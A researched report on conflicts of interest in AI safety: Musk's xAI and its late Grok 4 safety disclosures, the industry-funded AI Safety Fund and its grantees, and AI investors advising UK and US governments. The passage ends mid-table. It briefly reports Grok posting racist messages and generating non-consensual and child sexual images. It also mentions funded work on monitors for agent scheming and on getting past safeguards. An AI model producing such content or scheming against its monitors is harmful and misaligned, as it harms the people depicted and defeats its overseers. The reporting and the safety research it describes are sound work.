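| 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Musk's X.AI Corporation is founded, according to a state filing |
| Late March | The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter asking for a six-month pause, with Musk among the signatories |
| April | The press finds the filing and reports that Musk has bought thousands of processors for an AI project at Twitter |
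| July | Musk publicly launches xAI |
| November | xAI releases its chatbot, Grok |

Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who covered the trial, date the letter before the founding of Musk's AI company. But according to the filing reported in Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company*, the company came first, so Musk was already competing with the companies he asked to stop.

The letter asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. xAI had no model, so it could have spent that time hiring staff and installing processors while OpenAI waited. But more than a thousand people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had no rival company to promote. Musk's interest is a reason to discount his signature, but it has little bearing on the argument for a pause.

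At the trial in 2026, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked Musk why he hadn't disclosed his new company when he signed the letter. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of others had signed. This is a weak defence, because a non-binding letter works only by persuasion, and readers could reasonably want to know that a prominent signatory was starting a competitor.

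OpenAI said of the lawsuit that "this has always been about competition" (Fortune, 2025), and X.AI Corp. was indeed a plaintiff alongside Musk. Musk testified that AI would be safe only if the people building it were free from pressure to make money. He later acknowledged that xAI is run for profit (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). He agreed that the profit motive was a safety problem for every AI company, including his own, but defended xAI's structure by saying that "for-profit companies can be socially beneficial" (Aaj News, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*).

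The trial did not settle Musk's motives. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that an advisory jury found on 18 May 2026 that he had sued too late, and that the judge dismissed the claims the same day. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors never reached OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself acted improperly by hiring away its staff to build a rival. Musk said he would appeal.

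### xAI's safety record

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without publishing any safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Google and OpenAI had also released models before their safety documents were ready, but that most leading companies had published at least some information about their most powerful models. The same month, the Pentagon gave xAI a $200 million contract.

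xAI published a model card for Grok 4, a document describing its abilities and tests, about six weeks after the release. It also replaced a draft risk framework from February with a fuller version. The new framework set numerical limits. On restricted requests, such as those for help with biological weapons, a model had to answer fewer than one in twenty. On a test of honesty called MASK, it had to be dishonest less than half the time.

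These limits are easy to check, unlike many companies' promises. But a model that lied in 49 percent of the MASK cases would pass. The limit on restricted requests is based only on how often a model refuses them, not on what it could do if someone got around its safeguards.

Grok has also caused more ordinary harm. Axios reported that it had posted racist messages and created sexual images of adults without their consent and explicit images of children. Savitt hinted at this record at the trial, but Gonzalez Rogers excluded the safety details of particular products and the risk of human extinction from the case. The jury therefore heard little about how Musk's company compared with the one he was suing.

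### Dan Hendrycks's role

Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety and later wrote a paper with Schmidt, became xAI's safety adviser in 2023. According to TIME, he takes a $1 annual salary and owns no xAI shares, to avoid conflicts of interest. When he also became an adviser to Scale AI in 2024, he accepted $12 a year and no shares, Fortune (2024) reported. He was still advising xAI in April 2025.

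Hendrycks regards competition between AI companies as the largest source of risk. He told TIME that he raised this when he first met Musk, who "agreed we should not try to win the extinction race". He expected xAI to become a leading company whether or not he joined, and preferred to be there making its systems safer. Tallinn once made much the same argument for investing in AI companies, though Hendrycks can't profit from xAI's shares if he is wrong.

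Hendrycks's terms remove the most obvious conflict of interest but give him no power over the company. In November 2023 Musk was xAI's only listed director, according to Beltran (2023), so Hendrycks could advise against a release but had no vote to stop it. An unpaid adviser also has a reputation to protect. When critics said that xAI had not tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, Hendrycks denied it, but xAI had published no results that outsiders could use to check. His centre also helped to create MASK, the honesty test in xAI's framework. The reason was probably expertise, but it means that he advised the company and helped to write one of its tests.

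### SpaceX and the October 2026 pledges

xAI is now part of a much larger business. In 2025 it merged with the social network X in a deal that valued xAI at $80 billion, according to *xAI (company)*, a Wikipedia article. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought the combined business in early 2026 and listed its shares in June. Musk owned about 6.42 billion SpaceX shares that month.

On 19 October 2026, Musk promised to give one SpaceX share to every child in the United States in 2027, as the first of many such gifts. Anthropic had just announced that it would put 5 percent of its shares into a fund for public benefit. *Anthropic, Musk outline dueling approaches to AI-era philanthropy* (2026), a Reuters report published by Hindustan Times, contrasted Anthropic, which wants to give to nonprofits and particular groups of people, with Musk, who prefers to give shares directly to the public.

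凤凰网's *Anthropic设公共利益基金、马斯克赠SpaceX股票，AI财富分配方案引发关注* (2026), which drew on the same report, valued Musk's plan at about $11 billion for 72 million children, or about $153 per child, and Anthropic's fund at $75 billion to $100 billion. Musk's gift would use about 1.1 percent of his SpaceX shares. Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) warned that both plans may be less generous than they look.

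Musk's pledge includes no money for AI safety research. It would give tens of millions of families a small interest in the share price of a company that builds frontier AI models. Musk made his two largest known gifts for AI safety, the 2015 programme and the donations to OpenAI, before he founded xAI. When Savitt pointed out that he had started no nonprofit since OpenAI, Musk replied that he thought he had started one, "but they stole the charity" (Fortune, 2026).

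### Competition or long-standing concern

Musk was warning about AI and paying for safety research years before he founded xAI, so his concern cannot have begun as a way to protect the company. He also supported SB 1047, a California bill on frontier model testing that would probably have applied to xAI.

Commercial interest explains his behaviour since 2023 better. Musk told the court that xAI was smaller than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and unlikely to be the first to build AI as capable as humans. A general slowdown gives a company in that position time to catch up. Musk and xAI have also been fighting a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination that would restrict xAI's products.

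Unlike a passive shareholder, Musk has power over his company's safety tests. xAI could have published its tests of Grok 4 on the day of release with little effort and without anyone else's agreement, whereas a pause works only if competitors join it. xAI's failure to publish them then is stronger evidence about his priorities than his signature on the letter calling for a pause.

Musk may also sincerely fear advanced AI, but mainly when other people control it. That would explain why he tried to keep DeepMind from Page, why he sought control of OpenAI, and why he started xAI while asking others to pause. Savitt similarly implied that Musk's worries grew whenever someone else was in charge. An OpenAI employee testified that Musk called him a "jackass" for challenging him over AI safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

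If this is right, Musk can be sincere and still misjudge which rules are needed, because he would tend to underestimate the danger from his own company. His support for a rule would be more convincing if the rule delayed xAI at least as much as its larger competitors, as SB 1047 might have done, than if it paused AI development before xAI had a model.

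## The AI Safety Fund, paid for by AI companies and their investors

Schmidt and Tallinn, who both own part of Anthropic, have also given money to the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic helped set up. The fund pays outside researchers to develop tests of the most capable AI models, including those that Anthropic and the fund's other corporate backers sell.

### The October 2023 launch

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI formed the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as an industry body for AI safety. On 25 October that year, they announced the AI Safety Fund in a joint statement, which OpenAI published as *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). The four companies and four philanthropic partners together committed more than $10 million. The partners were Eric Schmidt, Jaan Tallinn, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation.

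The statement gives only the total, not how much the companies and the philanthropists each paid. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave $1 million, according to its *Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions* (2023), which is about a tenth of the total. At the launch, the Packard Foundation intended to contribute but had not formally committed any money. The Forum has since listed it as a supporter. Later lists name Schmidt Sciences instead of Schmidt himself.

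Earlier in 2023 the companies had promised the White House that they would help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their models. The Forum called the fund an important part of keeping that promise. Schmidt and Tallinn were therefore helping to pay for something Anthropic had already told the government it would do. Their gifts were trivial compared with the value of their shares, but were more closely linked to the company's obligations than any of Schmidt's university grants.

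### How Meridian ran the fund

The companies chose the Meridian Institute to run the fund. Meridian is a nonprofit consultancy that had worked mostly on subjects such as climate, food and public health. It had the support of an advisory committee, which was to include independent experts, experienced grantmakers and experts from AI companies. Meridian also planned to draw on Forum members' technical knowledge, according to a launch notice copied by Granted AI. Company staff could therefore advise on the fund's work from the start, though the launch documents don't give them a vote on grants.

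The first round of grants came in April 2024. Meridian approached researchers working on new ways to evaluate models, and did not hold an open competition, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The round funded only research on models that companies had already deployed.

The second round was open to anyone eligible. Meridian issued three calls in November and December 2024, and a proposal went through these steps:

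1. Meridian published a call that listed example topics. The calls carry Meridian's name but no individual authors.
2. Applicants had about six to nine weeks to submit a project lasting no more than a year. The limit was $600,000 for biosecurity and cybersecurity, and $500,000 for AI agents.
3. Evaluators, also unnamed, judged the proposals on eight criteria. These included the likely effect on safety, relevance to frontier models, the plan for peer review, and whether other people could use the results.
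4. Successful applicants signed a grant agreement. They also had to satisfy the fund's conflict-of-interest policy.

The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity said that the fund was independent of its funders and that critical views of them would not rule out a proposal. This should reassure a critic of OpenAI who wants to build a better biology test, but it is less reassuring for one who wants to study whether OpenAI keeps its safety promises, because none of the three calls for proposals lists that topic.

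### The Forum takes over

On 12 May 2025 the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was closing. It was in a financial crisis, which it blamed partly on shrinking funding for American nonprofits, and it expected to finish winding down by the end of September. The Forum then took over the fund.

This removed the intermediary between the companies and the grants. The Forum has the US tax status of a business association, not a charity. Its members fund it through fees and have representatives on its board, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. It does not lobby. The fund had previously advertised that its administrator was independent of the companies, but a notice on its website presented the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage of the move (AI Safety Fund).

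It is unclear who chose the second round's grantees. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes "a rigorous review process" and more than 100 proposals, but does not identify the reviewers or who made the final decision. Meridian may have finished much of the reviewing, since applicants had sent in their proposals by the end of January 2025, more than three months before it announced its closure. But the Forum did not name the grantees until 11 December.

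### The second round's grantees

Eleven organisations shared more than $5 million, an average of at least $450,000 each. The Forum did not sort the projects by subject, so the grouping below relies on their titles.

| Subject | Grantee | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | California Institute of Technology | Using AI to detect proteins that mimic known biological threats |
| Biosecurity | Faculty AI | Automated attempts to get dangerous biological help from models |
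| Biosecurity | FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments |
| Biosecurity and agents | SecureBio | Whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| Cybersecurity | Morgan State University | How people perform in security work with and without AI tools |
| Cybersecurity | Nemesys Insights | A benchmark for ICS (probably industrial control systems) and a study of how much AI helps people |
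| Cybersecurity | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Risks from AI agents that can operate a computer |
| AI agents | Apollo Research | Monitors that look for scheming by agents without seeing inside the model |
| AI agents | Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of agents |
| AI agents | University of Toronto | How penalties regulate groups of agents |
| General | FAR.AI | The gap between models' safeguards and their attackers |

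Two of the grantees, Faculty and FutureHouse, had ties to the fund's donors. If Tallinn still had his stake of almost 9 percent in Faculty, a fund he had helped pay for was giving money to a company he partly owned. He would have gained little, at most about $54,000 if Faculty had received the maximum of $600,000 and kept all of it as profit. Schmidt has backed FutureHouse since its launch, but it is a nonprofit laboratory, so he had no shares in it to gain from. Nothing in the announcement suggests that either man took part in the selection. But readers need to know about these ties to judge the grants, and the Forum did not mention them.

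As of September 2026, the news list on the Frontier Model Forum's website showed no further grants from the fund. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the remaining money will go to narrowly defined projects that address urgent obstacles to research. Less than half of the original sum can be left. The Forum is still active and has recently worked with its member companies on a common scale for rating how dangerous it is when someone gets past a model's cybersecurity safeguards (Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*).

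### Two tests of biological knowledge

The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes two tests that researchers completed with the fund's support in early 2025. The first round almost certainly funded both, since applications for the second had only just closed. The tests' developers, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, received money again in the second round.

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures whether a model can help somebody whose virus experiment has gone wrong. This practical knowledge matters because a person can follow a published method and still fail for reasons it doesn't mention. Outside experts checked the test's 322 questions, which come with original photographs and microscope images. In an April 2025 paper, SecureBio and its collaborators reported that OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8 percent of the questions correctly, while expert virologists with internet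 access averaged 22.1 percent on questions from their own specialities. SecureBio has made the questions available to companies' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

A high score does not prove that a model could help a beginner make a virus, because the test covers advice, and a beginner might not be able to carry out good advice or even know what to ask. Still, o3's score made it hard to argue that models had too little laboratory knowledge to be dangerous.

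Nemesys Insights divided the making and use of a bacterial weapon into stages and wrote roughly 1,000 prompts to test how much an AI model helps with each. A company that runs the full set can see at which stage its model helps most and concentrate its safeguards there. The Forum did not report results for any model. In June 2025, the prompts and the papers about them were still awaiting a review of whether publishing them would help attackers.

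The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, also agreed to pay for a laboratory study that addresses the weakness of written tests. Some beginners would attempt a procedure with several steps with help from a leading AI model, and others would attempt it with only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review the findings, and its review would determine whether and when they were published. This is sensible for dangerous biology and better than leaving the decision to the companies. But if the results stayed secret, outsiders could not easily tell whether they were too dangerous to publish or merely embarrassing.

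### How the topics compare with the companies' safety frameworks

In their safety frameworks, AI companies list the dangerous abilities they test for and explain what they will do if a model has them. When Meridian issued its calls in late 2024, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all covered biological weapons and models that act autonomously. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had thresholds for cyberattacks, while Anthropic was still studying the subject.

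The fund's calls asked for similar research. In its biosecurity call, the fund asked for tests of whether models could help people obtain pathogens, fix failed experiments or hide what they were making. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity asked for tests of whether models could find and exploit new weaknesses in software, and for studies comparing people who have AI help with people who don't.

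The fund's calls did not fully match the companies' frameworks. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents focused more on identifying and supervising agents than on measuring dangerous abilities. It also invited work on labelling AI-generated images, audio and video, which the companies' frameworks did not treat as a catastrophic risk, though no grantee's title mentions this. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but none of the calls listed that as a topic. The omission is surprising because outside tests would be especially useful for an ability that a company has more reason to want than to fear.

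In one call for proposals, the fund went beyond what its four corporate backers needed by seeking ways to stop people from removing the safeguards of open-weight models. This research would mainly help developers that release their models' weights, and the backers kept their most capable models closed.

The Forum has helped shape the frameworks as well as the tests. Meserole's *Annual Letter from the Executive Director* credits it with a "key role" in pioneering the frameworks. Company experts who think biological and cyber risks are the gravest would put them in their frameworks and then want good tests for them, and many independent researchers agree about those risks. But if those experts have overlooked a risk, the fund is unlikely to correct the mistake, because the companies influence both the list of risks and the supply of tests.

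### Do the companies choose their own examination?

The companies that back the fund will face the kind of tests it develops, and Schmidt and Tallinn could lose money if Anthropic does badly. All of these backers therefore have a reason to prefer that the fund work on tests the companies expect to pass, or on risks that are easy to fix.

The virology test is good evidence against a crude version of this objection, that company funding keeps researchers from publishing unwelcome results. OpenAI helped pay for the fund that supported the test, and the researchers published the finding that OpenAI's own model beat human experts at something dangerous. The test fits a subtler version better, that company funding favors research on problems companies can fix. A company can respond to a worrying virology score by adding a filter, but that wouldn't address evidence that it had ignored such a score.

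Defenders can reply that the companies have the access and the expertise. Access is a weaker argument than it sounds, because the fund mostly supported research on deployed models, which anyone with an account can query. Apollo Research's project, for instance, uses monitors that work without access to the model's internals. Expertise is a better argument, because company staff see how people try to misuse their models and know which existing tests have become too easy. That is a reason to consult them, which the fund could do without having the companies' own association manage the money.

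Defenders can also point out that an outside administrator chose the grantees. This argument is strong for the first round, even though company experts sat on the advisory committee. It is uncertain for the second round, and it will not apply to the remaining money unless the Forum appoints another administrator.

Four sets of documents would show how much influence the companies had:

- The advisory committee's comments on drafts of the calls would reveal whether company experts added or removed topics.
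- The reviewers' scores for all the second-round proposals, along with their declared conflicts of interest, would show whether the Forum followed their ranking.
- The agreement between Meridian and the Forum should state who has the final say over grants, and whether the companies' representatives on the board can overrule the staff.
- The signed grant agreements would show whether a funder can see results early, or delay or block their publication.

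The scores would probably be the most useful. If highly rated proposals on the companies' own conduct were rejected in favor of lower-rated ones on biology, the objection would be hard to answer. If nobody proposed work on the companies' conduct, the calls for proposals would deserve more attention, since researchers may have read the list of topics and decided not to apply.

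## AI investors inside British and American government bodies since 2023

Governments can choose their own tests for AI models instead of leaving the choice to an industry body. But they have also recruited AI investors to lead or advise on this work, partly because those investors know the companies and the researchers. Britain had one investor sell his main AI holdings, while the United States gave another a waiver for the holdings he kept. Most of these investors have no particular record of funding AI safety, but their conflict of interest is similar to that of investors who do.

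### Ian Hogarth's AI shares

In June 2023 the British government named Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, to chair its new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million to spend. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute later that year and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Hogarth, who owned shares in the AI company Anthropic, told a House of Lords committee in September 2023 that Britain should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework", according to UK Parliament's transcript.

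Hogarth's post was unpaid and part-time. Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* lists a commitment of 10 days a year for his last listed term. He kept his job as a partner at Plural, a venture firm.

He and Sarah Munby, then the top civil servant at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), went through all his investments and decided which ones the taskforce's work could affect. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* names four companies:

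- Anthropic
- Stability AI, which makes image generators
- Conjecture, a London start-up working on AI safety
- Lakera, which sells protection against attacks on AI systems

Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, the British AI firm in which Tallinn had invested, though officials had not required him to. He seems to have kept his shares in Stability AI, but arranged to receive no personal gain from them.

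The price of the shares he sold was their value in June 2023, when he became chair, not on the day of the sale. Shares in private companies can take months to sell, and if Anthropic's value doubled while he was looking for a buyer, he would get none of the increase. Once he had agreed to these terms, he could no longer make money on those shares by treating the companies gently.

The agreement also barred him from taking part in government purchases from companies in which he had a financial interest, and from passing on confidential information. At Plural, he had to withdraw from decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope, and from any direct economic interest in them. The agreement exempted money in a collective fund where he was only a passive minority investor.

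These rules depend heavily on which interests officials treat as conflicts. The register also lists Hogarth as a director of Oriole Networks, which develops optical networks for AI data centres. A safety test of a chatbot would hardly affect Oriole's value, so it was reasonable to treat the company differently from Anthropic. But Oriole would probably benefit if the AI industry expanded faster, and the register doesn't record how officials decided such cases.

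Hogarth said that selling his Anthropic shares cost him at least $10 million, according to *Πούλησε τις μετοχές της Anthropic και έχασε τουλάχιστον 10 εκατ. δολάρια* (Kornaraki, 2026), published two days after the company's listing. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who appointed him, later became an adviser to Anthropic.

### Sixteen months to publish the details

When the UK government announced Hogarth's appointment, it promised that he would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. Its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, said measures were "being put in place" but gave no deadline.

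At the September hearing, Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, asked Hogarth how he was managing his conflicts of interest. He described the review with Munby and said he welcomed scrutiny, but that commercial considerations were a reason to wait until the sales were finished. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, another witness that day, said he "particularly" welcomed Hogarth's appointment. Hogarth could not profit from this goodwill if his arrangement worked as DSIT later described it, but the public could not have known this at the time.

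Stowell wrote to the department ten days later. Munby (2023) replied in October that she and Hogarth had signed a statement of the measures, but that it was too commercially sensitive to publish. She offered to meet Stowell instead. Her letter shows that the department was still putting some of the measures in place four months into Hogarth's term.

That month, Byline Times (2023) questioned whether "public money is being funnelled towards private benefit", and asked what interests the other taskforce members had. The article also criticised the taskforce's links to effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a possible threat to human survival. The funding question was fair, given how little the government had published, but the article offered no evidence that the taskforce had favoured Hogarth's companies.

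After meeting Munby in private, the Lords committee said it was reassured. Its *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) found no suggestion of a link between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and the government's growing emphasis on AI safety in 2023. But the committee complained that the government had set no deadline for confirming the sales and had published too little about the other measures. It recommended outlining the measures for anyone appointed to a prominent AI post and stating publicly within six months that they were complete.

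The government agreed that conflicts of interest should be avoided, but its answer on this point did not address the six-month deadline. Donelan (2024), the science secretary, described the private declarations that researchers make when they join the institute. The committee had asked about public statements, and Hogarth was the institute's chair.

DSIT published the register on 18 October 2024, about sixteen months after Hogarth's appointment. It confirms that he sold the shares, but doesn't give the number, prices, buyers or dates. Readers therefore have to rely on Munby's word that Hogarth sold promptly and at the June 2023 value.

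The records of his term also conflict. The register gives its end date as 9 December 2025, and the parliamentary answer lists it among appointments that have ended, but the AI Security Institute's website still listed him as chair in June 2026. If he stayed on without a new entry in the register, the public can't tell whether the same restrictions still applied.

### The Alignment Project's money

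The AI Security Institute also runs a research fund, the Alignment Project, with money from AI companies and investors. It launched the fund in July 2025 to support work on making AI systems follow human intentions and remain under human control. Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic were among the first partners. OpenAI and Microsoft joined the following year, when the institute announced the first 60 grants and another £12 million, which brought the total to £27 million.

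Funding averages about £450,000 per project. Applicants could normally ask for between £50,000 and £1 million, but *The Alignment Project*, from the UK government, says the partners "may consider funding higher value projects". A company or philanthropist could therefore have more influence over the largest projects than over ordinary ones.

OpenAI is contributing £5.6 million, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. This is about a fifth of the total and almost half of the new money. When the fund opened, the UK government also announced up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. The announcements don't show how much of the rest comes from Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic or British taxpayers.

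It is also unclear who makes the final choice of projects. The 2025 announcement described the fund as "guided by" an expert advisory board, while the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* described it as "led by" the board. Schmidt Sciences' announcement described the institute as leading the fund. A board that chooses the grants is a much stronger safeguard than one that comments on a list the funders drew up.

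Besides Bengio and Kolter, the board includes the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out at the launch that Kolter also sits on OpenAI's board. This became more important when OpenAI joined the funders, because one of its directors was now advising on how to spend its money. The other experts reduce his influence, but Kolter should still stay out of decisions on projects that would particularly help or embarrass OpenAI.

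The fund's backers include venture investors, and Schmidt Sciences said the project would seek venture capital for companies that help businesses adopt AI safety tools. An investor in the coalition could hear about promising research early and buy shares in the company that sells it. This could bring useful tools to businesses faster, but it also gives the investor a reason to prefer research that leads to a product over research that shows a product should not be sold.

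The project also creates a conflict of interest for the institute, which tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models while running a fund that both companies help pay for. OpenAI's £5.6 million is small next to the £100 million the government had put into the institute by 2024, so the institute could survive without it. The risk would grow if the institute came to depend on the companies for more of its research.

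### Matt Clifford and the limits of recusal

ARIA, the British government funder, is another partner in the Alignment Project. Its chair, Matt Clifford, helped create Hogarth's taskforce. In September 2024 someone used the Freedom of Information Act to ask about his and another adviser's shareholdings in Faculty. DSIT released only part of the information in its *Response* (2024).

Two years later Clifford took a job at Anthropic dealing with governments outside North America, and planned to keep chairing ARIA. Officials learned of this on 31 July 2026 and agreed measures with him in August. McDonald (2026), the science minister, wrote that Clifford was to withdraw from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and that there would be safeguards against him using ARIA's information to help the company.

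Clifford's new job became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the dual role "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). On 6 September Clifford decided to resign, but agreed to stay for a two-month handover, during which ARIA could make no new partnerships with Anthropic.

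The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported that ARIA already used Anthropic's models under a commercial licence. ARIA and Anthropic both said Clifford had no part in their commercial discussions, and nobody has accused him of acting improperly. But recusal works best when few decisions require it. ARIA funds so much AI research that its chair might have had to recuse himself regularly, and outsiders could not check whether he did so often enough.

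British officials still rely on recusal elsewhere. In May 2026 the government faced questions about Suzanne Ashman, a venture capitalist chosen to run its Sovereign AI Fund, which invests public money. She must recuse herself from decisions where she has a conflict of interest, according to Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund*. The fund's investment committee can decide on a single company without her, but a decision to favour a whole part of the industry is harder to delegate.

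### David Sacks's waivers

The criminal statute that applied to Schmidt's commission also lets a regular US government official take part in decisions that affect his investments if he gets a written waiver. The official must first disclose the investment, and the person who appointed him must find it "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect" his service. The public can request a copy of the waiver.

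Federal ethics rules allow the government to consider an official's total wealth when deciding whether an investment is substantial. This helps very rich officials, because a $2 million stake would be most of an ordinary official's savings but only 1 percent of a $200 million fortune. The comparison makes some sense as a guess about how much the investment would tempt the official, but the company gains just as much from a favourable decision in either case.

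David Sacks, a founder of the venture firm Craft Ventures, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. He received two conflict-of-interest waivers that year, one for each subject. According to both, he had sold or was selling most of the relevant assets, and his remaining holdings met the legal test for a waiver.

In November 2025 the New York Times published an investigation of Sacks's finances. It counted 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His filings classified 438 of his technology investments as software or hardware, although those companies advertised AI products or described themselves as AI businesses. The filings did not give the value of the AI stakes he had kept or the dates he sold the others.

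The 449 stakes don't prove a large conflict of interest, since many may have been tiny or held through funds, and almost every software company was advertising some use of AI by 2025. But if most software companies have become AI companies, selling shares in a few well-known AI developers removes less of an investor's financial interest in AI policy than it would have a few years earlier.

Sacks replied that the newspaper had strung together anecdotes that did not support its headline. His spokeswoman called the allegation of a conflict false and said that he had followed the rules, that government ethics officials had told him which kinds of AI investment to sell, and that public service had cost him money. Even if all of this is true, he could still have gained from policies that raised the value of the investments he kept, and he was given the waiver because he still had a financial interest.

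### The president's science council and the Super Intelligence Force

In January 2025, Trump re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, with Sacks and the president's science adviser as co-chairs. His appointments in March 2026 included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle, the venture investor Marc Andreessen, and Safra Catz, who had served on Schmidt's commission.

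Some of their holdings are well documented, mainly because of securities law. Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes, Ellison owns roughly two-fifths of Oracle, and Huang has a few percent of Nvidia. As directors or executives of listed companies, they must report trades in those companies' shares within days. Andreessen's interests are harder to see because his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests mostly in private companies, including OpenAI and xAI.

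The council's members normally disclose their other investments only in confidence, as Schmidt did, and the exception for broad policy covers them too. Huang can therefore advise the president on AI in general, even though Nvidia will sell more chips under almost any policy that increases the use of AI.

Two former venture investors, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, help lead the Super Intelligence Force, formed in October 2026. Michael, a former Uber executive, became the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering in 2025. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he became director of the Office of Personnel Management, also in 2025. The force has commissioned a report on AI risks, so its leaders' past and present investments are relevant to how much readers should trust its choice of risks.

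Michael and Kupor needed Senate approval for their 2025 posts, which brought stricter disclosure rules than part-time advisers face. Nominees must publish a list of their assets and an agreement stating what they will sell and which decisions they will avoid. In office, they must also report most share trades. The two men's asset lists and agreements date from before the force existed, and an agreement written for a personnel director may not cover every decision about superintelligence.

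### What the public can check

The three approaches leave outsiders with different information:

| | Sale (Hogarth) | Waiver (Sacks) | Public disclosure (Senate-confirmed officials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which AI companies he owned | Five named after 16 months | Listed, but often labelled as software or hardware | Listed before confirmation |
| How much the shares were worth | Not published | Not published for the AI stakes he kept | Published in broad ranges |
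| When he sold | Not published | Not published | Published for most shares |
| Whether he can still profit | No, for the companies sold | Yes | Yes, for anything he keeps |

Selling the shares does the most to remove the conflict, and fixing the price at the date of appointment keeps the appointee from profiting if they rise in value before the sale is complete. Hogarth's case shows that a government can do this with private AI shares and still get a well-qualified chair. The weakness in his case was secrecy, because for over a year the public had to trust the government that he was selling the right holdings.

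A waiver is useful because it names the official who made the decision and gives a reason that critics can dispute. But it lets the adviser keep his investments, and readers of Sacks's waiver couldn't judge the claim that his remaining stakes were insubstantial, because they couldn't see what those stakes were worth.

Disclosure also leaves the conflict in place unless the official sells, but it lets journalists compare his decisions with his holdings while he is still in office. The British government could have published the names of Hogarth's four companies in June 2023 without revealing a price or a buyer. The commercial argument for secrecy was much stronger for the terms of the sales than for the names. Even so, the British public eventually learned more about Hogarth's AI shares than Americans learned about Schmidt's from the commission he chaired.

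## Whether testing rules protect large AI companies from smaller rivals

Critics of AI safety laws often argue that mandatory tests would entrench large companies at the expense of smaller ones. Their argument has four steps:

1. Much of the cost of testing a model is the same for a large company as for a small one.
2. The same cost takes a bigger share of a small company's money.
3. Large companies help to write the standards, which therefore tend to match what those companies already do.
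4. Their shareholders pay for some of the research on which the standards rely.

If all four are true, Schmidt and Tallinn may have helped protect Anthropic from smaller rivals by funding research on tests, whether or not they meant to. But the argument depends on how much testing costs, because the cost can burden small companies more than large ones and still be too low to keep any of them out of the market.

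### Why an established company might want regulation

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that one of their main aims is to keep out new competitors. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new major airline start since the board's creation in 1938. A few airlines gained a lot from this, so they had much more reason to lobby than passengers, who each lost only a little.

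Bruce Yandle (1983) added that such rules often have sincere supporters too. His example in *Bootleggers and Baptists* was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers profited from because legal shops were shut. In AI policy, safety campaigners would be the Baptists and established companies the bootleggers. An investor-donor can be both. The theory explains why a law passes but is little help in judging whether it is good, because the law's sincere supporters may be right.

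In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a company can profit from a rule that raises the market price by more than it raises the company's average cost. Suppose a rule costs a large company 1 cent per unit and its rivals 10 cents. If the market price rises by 4 cents, the large company earns an extra 3 cents per unit.

Testing fits this model imperfectly. A yearly test costs the same however many customers a company has, so it doesn't make an additional customer more expensive to serve, and rivals already in the market have little reason to raise their prices. Prices would rise mainly if the cost of testing drove some companies out of the market or kept others from entering. Critics therefore have to show that some companies would leave or stay out, which is harder than showing that small companies pay proportionately more.

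### A hypothetical $2 million testing duty

Suppose a law requires developers of frontier models to run tests that cost each of them $2 million a year. The table shows the share of revenue three hypothetical companies would spend on these tests.

| Yearly revenue | No exemption | Exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.004% | 0.004% |
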